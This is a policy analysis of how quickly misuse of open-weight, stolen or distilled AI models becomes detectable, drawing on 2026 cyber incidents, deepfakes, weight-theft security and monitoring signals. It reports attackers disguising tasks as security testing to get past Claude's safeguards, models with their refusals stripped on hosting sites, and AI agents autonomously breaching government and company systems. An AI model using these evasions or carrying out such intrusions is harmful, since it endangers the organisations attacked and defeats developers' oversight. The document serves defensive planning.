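Three weeks later, the NCSC said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The announcement came eight to twelve weeks after the rise began, depending on when in September it started.

The November statements do not necessarily contradict each other. The earlier one concerned attacks on the many newly discovered flaws, while the later one concerned AI agents attacking familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys. Officials watching for attacks on the new flaws could have missed a rise in attacks on familiar weaknesses.

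### Can anyone trace the attacks to GLM-5.3?

The NCSC attributed the rise largely to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models through the developers' own APIs. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency named six frameworks, with Artex the most prominent, but did not name GLM-5.3. Attackers reportedly also used Artex in a break-in at the European Commission in October. A framework can usually work with more than one model, so the use of Artex does not show which model the attackers connected to it.

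Attackers also had access to other open models, including GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table lists the main model releases and tests alongside the reported attacks.

| 2026 | Models and tests | Attacks and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Glasswing (7th) | |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 (16th) | |
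| July | Kimi K3's weights due by the 27th | |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 (14th) and releases its weights (about the 28th) | AI agents attack Taiwan's government (reported the week of the 14th); attackers exploit a GitLab flaw soon after disclosure (reported the 20th) |
| September | CAISI (17th) and Anthropic (29th) publish assessments of GLM-5.3 | Attackers exploit another GitLab flaw within a day (reported the 11th); the NCSC's "marked rise" begins |
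| October | Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute publish tests of GLM-5.3 | Surge in Japanese breach reports; PHP2Shell (21st); the FBI dates its campaigns from at least this month |
| November | | The NCSC announces the rise (24th) |

The August attacks are especially useful for comparison because the public did not yet have GLM-5.3's weights. In the week Z.ai announced the model, researchers at the security company Dream said attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. On 20 August, hackers were reported to be already using a newly disclosed GitLab flaw that let them change or delete public projects (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*). Three weeks later, with GLM-5.3 available, attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After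 Disclosure*).

Attackers exploited GitLab quickly both before and after GLM-5.3's release, so rapid exploitation did not start with the model. Two cases are too few to determine whether GLM-5.3 increased the number of such attacks, and neither report establishes that the attackers used AI.

The lack of a proven link is also only weak evidence that the model was harmless. When someone runs an open model on private hardware, the developer has no record of it, and victims usually see what an attacker did but not which model suggested it. However, the Japanese institute cites a report of attackers placing an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked, where an investigator might find it. Such public evidence for GLM-5.3 would settle much of the argument.

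Until then, a planner can only give a range. If GLM-5.3 contributed to the rise the NCSC saw in September, harm on a noticeable scale began within about five weeks of its release. If the rise was due to GLM-5.2, the interval was between 11 and 15 weeks. The rise could also have come from resold access to closed models, in which case the release of open weights was not the starting point.

### An acceleration or a step change?

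Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that the warnings had been exaggerated. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had passed the level of ability that made Mythos Preview alarming, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public sign that much had changed. In Lambert's view, the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert thought incidents would have increased, but that this would have been more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk".

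Lambert treated the warnings as a testable prediction. The statements Lambert later collected include one from April by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

The Japanese surge was already under way when Lambert's post appeared. Black October came two weeks later, and the NCSC later dated the rise in attacks to the month before the post. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, and gave more credit to people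 who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe.

In the second post, Lambert uses Epoch AI's Firefox test to argue that finding an exploit is only one step toward actual harm. He also argues that open models help to balance attack and defence. For example, when guardrails on American models got in the way of investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 instead.

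Anthropic bases its reading on what attackers are able to do. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but its main measurement is consistent with the findings of the Japanese institute and CAISI. Attackers can also have a capability before any of them has used it. By 6 October GLM-5.3 had been public for less than six weeks, a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for someone else to discover and report it.

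The attackers' actual behavior fits Lambert's description better. The NCSC found that they were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not have obtained otherwise. The agents were simply faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

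However, a large enough acceleration can do the damage people feared from a step change. If each attack stays the same but attackers make eight times as many, hospitals and small firms with poor security suffer far more break-ins, and the people who help them recover may run short of time. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were already strained in October. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects the imbalance to continue for a while because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.

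The evidence up to early December supports a serious acceleration in attacks, partly caused by open models, but it doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed. That uncertainty matters less for setting a detection timeline than for deciding whether Z.ai should have released the model, because the rise was well under way by the time a government announced it, whichever model the attackers used.

### Sexual deepfakes appear within days

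Hacking takes some time because an attacker has to find a target and get past its defences. Sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) can take less time because the user of an image model needs only a picture of the victim. The harm begins when somebody makes or shares the deepfake.

Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Two days later, Wiggers's *Deepfakes for all* (TechCrunch, 2022) described discussions on the forum 4chan devoted to AI-generated images of nude celebrities. The model had leaked there before its official release, so some of the misuse may have begun earlier.

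The same thing happened with video. Alibaba released its open video model Wan 2.1 in February 2025, and hobbyists started making pornography with it about 24 hours later, according to Maiberg's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* (404 Media, 2025). Members of a separate community that makes sexual images of real people without their consent were already discussing how good the model was.

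Figures for the most serious images came much later. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, published its first large study of AI-generated material in October 2023, 14 months after Stable Diffusion's release. It had found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity also counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

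These counts do not separate open models from closed ones, and they depend on where analysts looked. They still suggest that misuse first appeared within a day or two of release but reached large volumes only after a year or more, when the tools had become better and easier to use. A planner who waited for official statistics to show those volumes would be far too late to influence the release. Checks after publication, however frequent, could not prevent the first cases either, so for this kind of harm the useful check comes before the weights are public.

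### Biological harm has to pass through a laboratory

Causing biological harm requires obtaining materials and doing practical work with living organisms, and a model can speed up only part of that. The best evidence on how much difference a model makes is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026).

The researchers had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the core set of tasks. The completion rate was 5.2 percent (about four people) with AI and 6.6 percent (about five people) without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

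The detailed results are less reassuring. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI hindering beginners slightly, having no effect or helping them substantially, but they are evidence against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks.

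The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from a model. The models it used were old by the time the results came out. If open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months, as they have in hacking, the open models of early 2026 were about as good as those in the trial, so its findings were roughly current for open weights. Stronger open models have appeared since, and no comparable trial seems to have tested them.

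The slow laboratory work gives defenders time they do not have with deepfakes. It also gives them chances to detect preparations, for example when somebody orders materials. But nobody appears to have documented a biological attack that depended on an open-weight model, so there is no dated case to estimate the time to harm from. "Months or longer" is a reasonable guess for a novice. The time could be much shorter for a skilled group that had already made its preparations, which is what the IAEA assumes of a state.

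Casper, Kamachee and colleagues examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has happened and works backwards to its likely causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

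Such predictions can make a later investigation more useful, although they can't supply the missing interval. After the hacking wave of 2026, people argued about what the earlier warnings had claimed. If a biological attack occurs, investigators will be able to compare it with forecasts written beforehand, including forecasts of which decisions before and after a model's release would make an attack easier.

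## What changes when weights are stolen?

Stealing a model's weights resembles nuclear diversion more than releasing them does, because the adaptation time starts before anyone but the thief knows about the theft. But the owner might notice in time to act.

### From break-in to first use

A theft has four stages: intrusion, copying, discovery and first use. Intrusion lasts from the first unauthorised access until the thief can reach the weights. Copying ends when a complete copy is outside the developer's control. Discovery can come at any point after the intrusion begins, or may never happen.

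A thief can start using a model almost immediately after copying its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things the thief needs: computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it, and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

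Let *B* be the number of days from the break-in to a complete copy, and *E* the number until the break-in is discovered. If *E* is shorter than *B*, the developer can cut the thief off before losing the model. If *E* is longer, the thief has had the model for *E* − *B* days before any response begins. Nuclear inspectors can visit more often, but they can't make plutonium take longer to machine. An AI developer can both shorten *E* by noticing intruders sooner and lengthen *B* by making the weights slower to copy.

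### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Nobody appears to have published discovery times for stolen weights. The nearest figures cover ordinary break-ins at companies of all kinds, and the newest are in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the security company Mandiant's investigations from 2025. Intruders had been in the victim's network for a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities.

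The longer figure is the better guide to weight theft. Unlike a criminal who must reveal a break-in to collect a ransom, someone who wants to use a stolen model in secret has no reason to reveal the theft.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that adapting a model takes one month and causing harm takes three. If a thief copies the weights on the first day and the developer notices after 122 days, the four months are over and no time remains to respond. If the copying takes 30 days, the thief has had the model for 92 days when the developer notices, which leaves about a month to respond.

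Some intruders stay much longer, and Kutscher reports cases of nearly 400 days involving malicious software on network equipment that ordinary security tools do not cover. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so when they find such an intruder, they can't tell how the break-in began or everything the intruder accessed. An AI developer in that position might not be able to establish whether anyone had copied the weights, let alone when. A cautious planner would have to assume that the weights were copied at the start of the intrusion.

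Victims in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the other cases, the evidence came from outside, which is less likely if a thief runs a stolen model quietly on private machines.

Mandiant's averages leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true times are probably longer. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. But a leading AI developer probably watches its weights more closely than an average company watches its network.

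### Making the weights slower to copy

The weights of leading models can reach terabytes, according to RAND, and their size makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. The copying time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to 1.7 megabytes per second, the copy takes about 14 days, which is Mandiant's median for how long an intruder goes unnoticed. For the copy to take 122 days, the limit has to be about 190 kilobytes per second.

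The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

The disagreement is partly about scale. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 190 kilobytes per second is enough for roughly 950 people to receive answers at once, at 50 tokens per second each. That would be plenty for a research group but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Such a service could divide its users among many small groups of machines, each with its own limit, but every group would need a copy of the weights, and the developer would have to monitor the total data leaving all the groups.

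Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar limit to stop groups of chips from joining a large, secret training run. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside that can still deliver text answers. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology. If so, the same hardware might also slow a theft, although they did not design it for that.

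Limiting a data centre's outgoing data does not protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops but expects this to become less common. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, partly because other protections depend on it.

Developers can also try to detect theft sooner. They can log every use of the weights, monitor for unusual activity with software, and plant decoys that no legitimate user would touch. RAND's stricter recommendations include testing security by having staff and automated tools try to steal the weights. A developer that timed these tests could measure *E* for its own systems instead of using Mandiant's figures. However, staff may be easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service.

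### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the five security levels commonly used to discuss how well developers protect weights. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker and includes the measures from the levels below. The table lists some of the measures that affect how long a theft takes or how soon someone notices it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Measures that affect timing |
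|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Monitoring of all copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying; automated alerts; decoys |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; practice thefts |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

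RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed much more about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

No leading developer appears to have said publicly which of the five levels it meets in 2026. The speaker in *Security* also notes the lack of public information before offering a personal estimate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company would take days or months to notice a theft. A government setting a detection timeline would have to ask developers for this information confidentially.

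### The leaks of 2023 and 2024

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. Seven days later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan. Meta had given the files to people outside the company, so nobody had to break in to get them. The leak was also discovered immediately, because the leaker wanted others to have the model.

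RAND counts LLaMA as the only definite case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also mentions an arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

LLaMA is poor evidence about how long a secret theft would take, but good evidence about how long a limited release can stay limited. Z.ai avoided the risk Meta took by keeping its partners' early access to GLM-5.3 within controlled environments.

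### Two incidents in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, as part of a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws. The agents got in through business software from other companies and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had previously spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

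Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. The company told Chowdhary (*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026) that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

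That is far quicker than Mandiant's median of 14 days. But Anthropic said only that it had flagged "some" of the activity, and neither side appears to have published the time between the first entry and the first alert. An authorised tester also has less reason to hide than a spy. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the findings and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

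The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) adds in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic had found no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. According to Ifeng, he considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. The incident shows how quickly AI agents can get past a company's outer defences, but not how long they would need to reach the weights.

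The other incident involved an employee. On 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in one of its conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company saying that one of its engineers had planted the device "a few days earlier". OpenAI installed a camera, which the FBI said filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken any weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to an Ifeng report from November 2026.

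A recorder captures conversations, which can be valuable to a rival even without the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods behind a model. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this. Someone who learns such a method still has to train a model, so the delay is much longer than with stolen weights. But the developer may never find out that it has lost anything.

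### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is a slower way to take a model's abilities than stealing its weights. Developers often distil their own models, which is legitimate. In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly accused Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distil Claude without permission.

In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, the total had reached nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, with 151 million attributed to Alibaba,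 according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

These accusations come from a competitor, Anthropic, and rest mainly on its own records. They also include little information about how long detection took. Only the June accusation seems to have included dates, which imply that the campaign lasted between one and three months. Anthropic might have noticed the campaign well before it ended and needed the remaining time to identify who was responsible.

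The September figures give only a loose upper limit on how long Alibaba's campaign ran before the accusation. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so a campaign against these two models could have lasted at most about seven months by then.

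Distillation, in which another company trains its model on the outputs of the developer's model, resembles what nuclear safeguards call protracted diversion, where material is taken gradually. Copying the weights is closer to abrupt diversion, where it is taken all at once. The developer has a record of each exchange in a distillation campaign, and stopping the campaign halfway leaves the other company with only half the data. Late detection is therefore still useful against distillation, but much less so once a thief has a complete copy of the weights.

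The records can be hard to interpret, though. In the campaign reported in June, accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each, or about 14 a day over 12 weeks, which is no more than an enthusiastic customer might have. Limits on individual accounts would hardly have affected the campaign, so Anthropic had to find patterns across thousands of accounts.

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic says that Chinese developers passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Some companies may have hidden their activity among these genuine requests.

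Public exposure does not seem to have ended the practice. The number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba was about five times higher in September than in June. Accounts of the accusations do not make clear whether the September figure includes the June one, or how much of the increase came from Anthropic finding older activity it had missed.

Stolen weights need a separate timeline, because a theft can immediately cut the open-weight lag from the measured four to seven months to zero. A company that distils a model still has to train its own before anyone can misuse the result. If it then publishes the weights, the measured lag already includes any time that distillation saved, so a planner should not subtract that time again.

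## What can still be detected once weights are public?

The developer of a closed model can sometimes see users preparing to do harm. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor all its users, and most of the remaining evidence appears only after an attack.

### What the developer of a closed model sees

The developer of a closed model can link each request to an account, compare it with other customers' requests and ban the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody could compile a similar count for a model that people run on their own machines.

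Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators claimed to be testing defences for security firms and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

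Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, so each ban came within about ten days of the first detection. Planners would most like to know how many days passed between the group's first activity and its detection, but they can't calculate this for the most famous case because Anthropic did not publish the date of the group's first request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a small team in Russia that began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic had banned the team's accounts by the end of August, at most about 15 weeks later. The team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

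In another case, an automatic filter blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude, and banned the linked accounts the same month. The operator returned within days. The platform also used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

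Developers of closed models can learn of a project very early. A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic can also catch propaganda campaigns while people are still writing the material, but it can't follow them once they go live. When someone runs an open model on private hardware, outsiders see nothing until the results reach the world.

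Developers that keep their weights closed can't see all misuse either. One criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and a lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. When keys are stolen, the developer's records point to their rightful owners. The biology platform used a version of the service that keeps no record of requests. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also ran a second model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

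### The signals that remain

The table starts with the signals that can appear before any harm. The delays are rough because they come from the few cases with usable dates.

| Signal | Who sees it | How late it comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified models on hosting sites | Anyone | Days to weeks after upload | Models that people modify and keep to themselves |
| Requests to companies that run open models | The company | Possibly the same day | Private machines; requests the company does not keep |
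| Orders for synthetic DNA | The supplier | Before delivery | Suppliers that do not screen; organisms a laboratory already has |
| Security firms' investigations | The firm and its client, later the public | Days to about six weeks after an attack | Attacks nobody notices; often the model |
| Breach and incident reports | Regulators and cyber agencies | Two to three months for a national trend | The model and often the method |
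| Software vulnerability records | Anyone | No fixed relation to an attack | Attacks that use stolen passwords |

### Modified models on hosting sites

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 11 November, reported that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed a model's protections. Many more remained in November.

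Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker notes, a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other models from the same uploader, including a second version of GLM-5.3 that refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face did not explain the difference when Stokel-Walker asked.

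The count shows that people remove protections routinely and in public. It is a poor measure of danger, because a small, outdated model can carry the same tag as a version of GLM-5.3, and one uploader may post several versions of the same model. It also doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or what they did with them. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count leaves out modified models without the tag, as well as any that attackers never share. It dates from July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

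For a detection timeline, upload dates are more useful than totals. The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed, which was advertised for attacks, was online by early October, so somebody had produced it within about five or six weeks of the weights' release, and perhaps much sooner. An independent group could record when the first modified copies of each leading model appear, then test whether they still work well and what they refuse. This would require only public information and would give an upper limit on how long it takes to adapt each new model.

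Checking a whole site is feasible, at least for simple problems. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November that found malware in five. The account behind the largest campaign had uploaded its files on 22 and 24 November, and the researcher published the findings on the 27th. By then people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still available on another service.

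Those files threatened the people who downloaded them, a different danger from that posed by a model that helps attackers. Malware is also easier to detect automatically than missing refusals, because a tester has to run a model to see what it refuses. But the 6,500 tagged models are only about 0.2 percent of the repositories in the November scan, and a tester could start with copies of the few strongest models.

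### Companies that run open models for customers

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own machines. These companies could monitor accounts and requests much as Anthropic does, and might notice misuse the same day. But the users of one open model are spread over many companies, and each company sees only its own customers. If one company bans an attacker, the attacker can move to another or rent servers and run the model there.

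There is little evidence about how closely these companies monitor requests. The best is Epoch AI's Firefox test, which no company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked, though a company might have seen the requests and accepted the team's explanation that this was a security exercise. Attackers used much the same explanation to get help from Anthropic's Claude in 2025, and Anthropic caught them only because it also watched for patterns over time.

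A company that keeps no record of requests can still filter them as they arrive, but it cannot later check what a suspicious customer did over the previous month.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who plans to build a dangerous organism may have to order DNA. Many suppliers compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. This gives them a chance to stop the work before it can cause harm, no matter which AI model the customer used, if any.

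Screening DNA orders is most useful against people who have to buy all their materials. Anthropic banned a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus, so DNA suppliers might have seen only part of its work. Screening also can't detect the months of planning before an order, when a model may have helped most.

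### Evidence after an attack

The attack on Taiwan's government in the summer of 2026 shows that an investigation can take weeks to reach the public. Over four days in early July, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry noticed unusual activity that month and began issuing advisories on 20 July. Officials therefore knew within about three weeks, but the security company Dream did not publish its findings until 12 August, five or six weeks after the attack.

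Incident reports take longer to show a trend. The NCSC announced the autumn's rise in attacks eight to twelve weeks after it began. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that there are many documented cases of other harms, such as AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

Vulnerability records are public and quick to search, but they count flaws rather than attacks and miss whole kinds of break-in. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* points out that the Taiwan attack did not depend on one known flaw, so a defender who watched only these records would have had no warning. The records also omit stolen passwords and access keys, which enabled many of the break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 cases.

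### Which model did the attacker use?

An investigator who reconstructs an attack finds commands, stolen passwords and altered files. A person or any capable model could have produced them.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems that month, it did not know which model had driven the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The company had detected the intrusion within about a week of the attacker's first action. It later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, according to its technical timeline.

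*Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing them. That was 12 days after the first recorded action. OpenAI was unusually well placed to know because it was running the tests. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on private machines, no company could have identified the source of the attack.

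The model used in the Taiwan case is still unknown. CyberScoop reported that the attackers used open-source AI models, but Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, and that they had built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks. "Open-source" may describe those frameworks rather than the model.

Attackers sometimes make mistakes that reveal which model they used. In November an agent running on the Artex framework published malicious files on Hugging Face and tested them on its own machine, which leaked its secrets. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the leaked data identified the model as GPT-5.4. That model is closed, so an attacker's use of a freely available framework does not show that the model behind it is open-weight.

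Security firms can also identify which model a group uses by watching the group for long enough. Lee cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. But this depends on a few specialised firms. Lee adds that the companies that make Chinese models do not report criminal uses of their products, so investigators can't expect the kind of help from them that OpenAI provides.

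Even attackers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found a reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude, but the reseller passed their requests to a different model.

People usually detect misuse of open-weight models by noticing the harm, since hardly anyone sees the conversion itself. The timing condition requires that the detection delay *D* plus the response time *R* not exceed *L* + *C* + *H*, the open-weight lag plus the adaptation time plus the time to harm. If the first warning is the harm itself, *D* is already at least *L* + *C* + *H*, so no response can be quick enough to prevent that first harm.

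With the invented figures used earlier (six months for *L*, one for *C* and three for *H*), the first harm comes in month 10. If officials recognise the trend two or three months later and need another two to respond, protection begins in month 14 or 15. It can still prevent later attacks, which matters when attacks are becoming more frequent. But preventing the first attacks requires a signal that appears before the harm, such as a test of the model's abilities, a modified copy on a hosting site, a suspicious customer or a DNA order.

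### Would new duties reveal more?

Critics want hosting sites to do more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely distributing models without protections creates obvious risks. Determined criminals can remove protections themselves, but a site that offers a model with its protections already removed makes it available to everyone else too. Sites could be required to test modified copies of the most capable models, apply their own policies consistently and disclose what they remove.

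The main objection is that most people who want such models may have good reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Weidmann has an interest in saying so, but Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help defenders investigate flaws, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its own break-in. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants a middle way that lets researchers customise a model without removing every protection.

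Requiring sites to test what modified models can do and publish the results would avoid much of this dispute, because sites could do so without removing the models. Removing a model leaves downloaded copies in use and might drive uploaders to sites that publish no figures. Planners would then lose one of the few early signals.

Companies that run open models should keep requests for a limited time and check them for misuse. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some data retention and checks on who the users are. It is writing about its own models, but the reasoning applies equally to companies that serve someone else's. Its experience also suggests that a short retention period can be enough. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts.

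Most of the 35 projects were ordinary civilian science. The privacy objection is that Anthropic had to examine many harmless projects to find the few worrying ones. Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets may choose a service because it keeps no data, and stored requests could also be stolen.

Monitoring also takes staff time. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, 50 of whom are preparing attacks, and its software flags 90 percent of those 50 and 1 percent of everyone else. Staff would have to review about 1,045 accounts to find 45 attackers. A large company could afford the staff, but a small one might stop offering the strongest models or move to a country without the rule. Requiring monitoring only for the few most capable models would reduce the work and affect fewer people.

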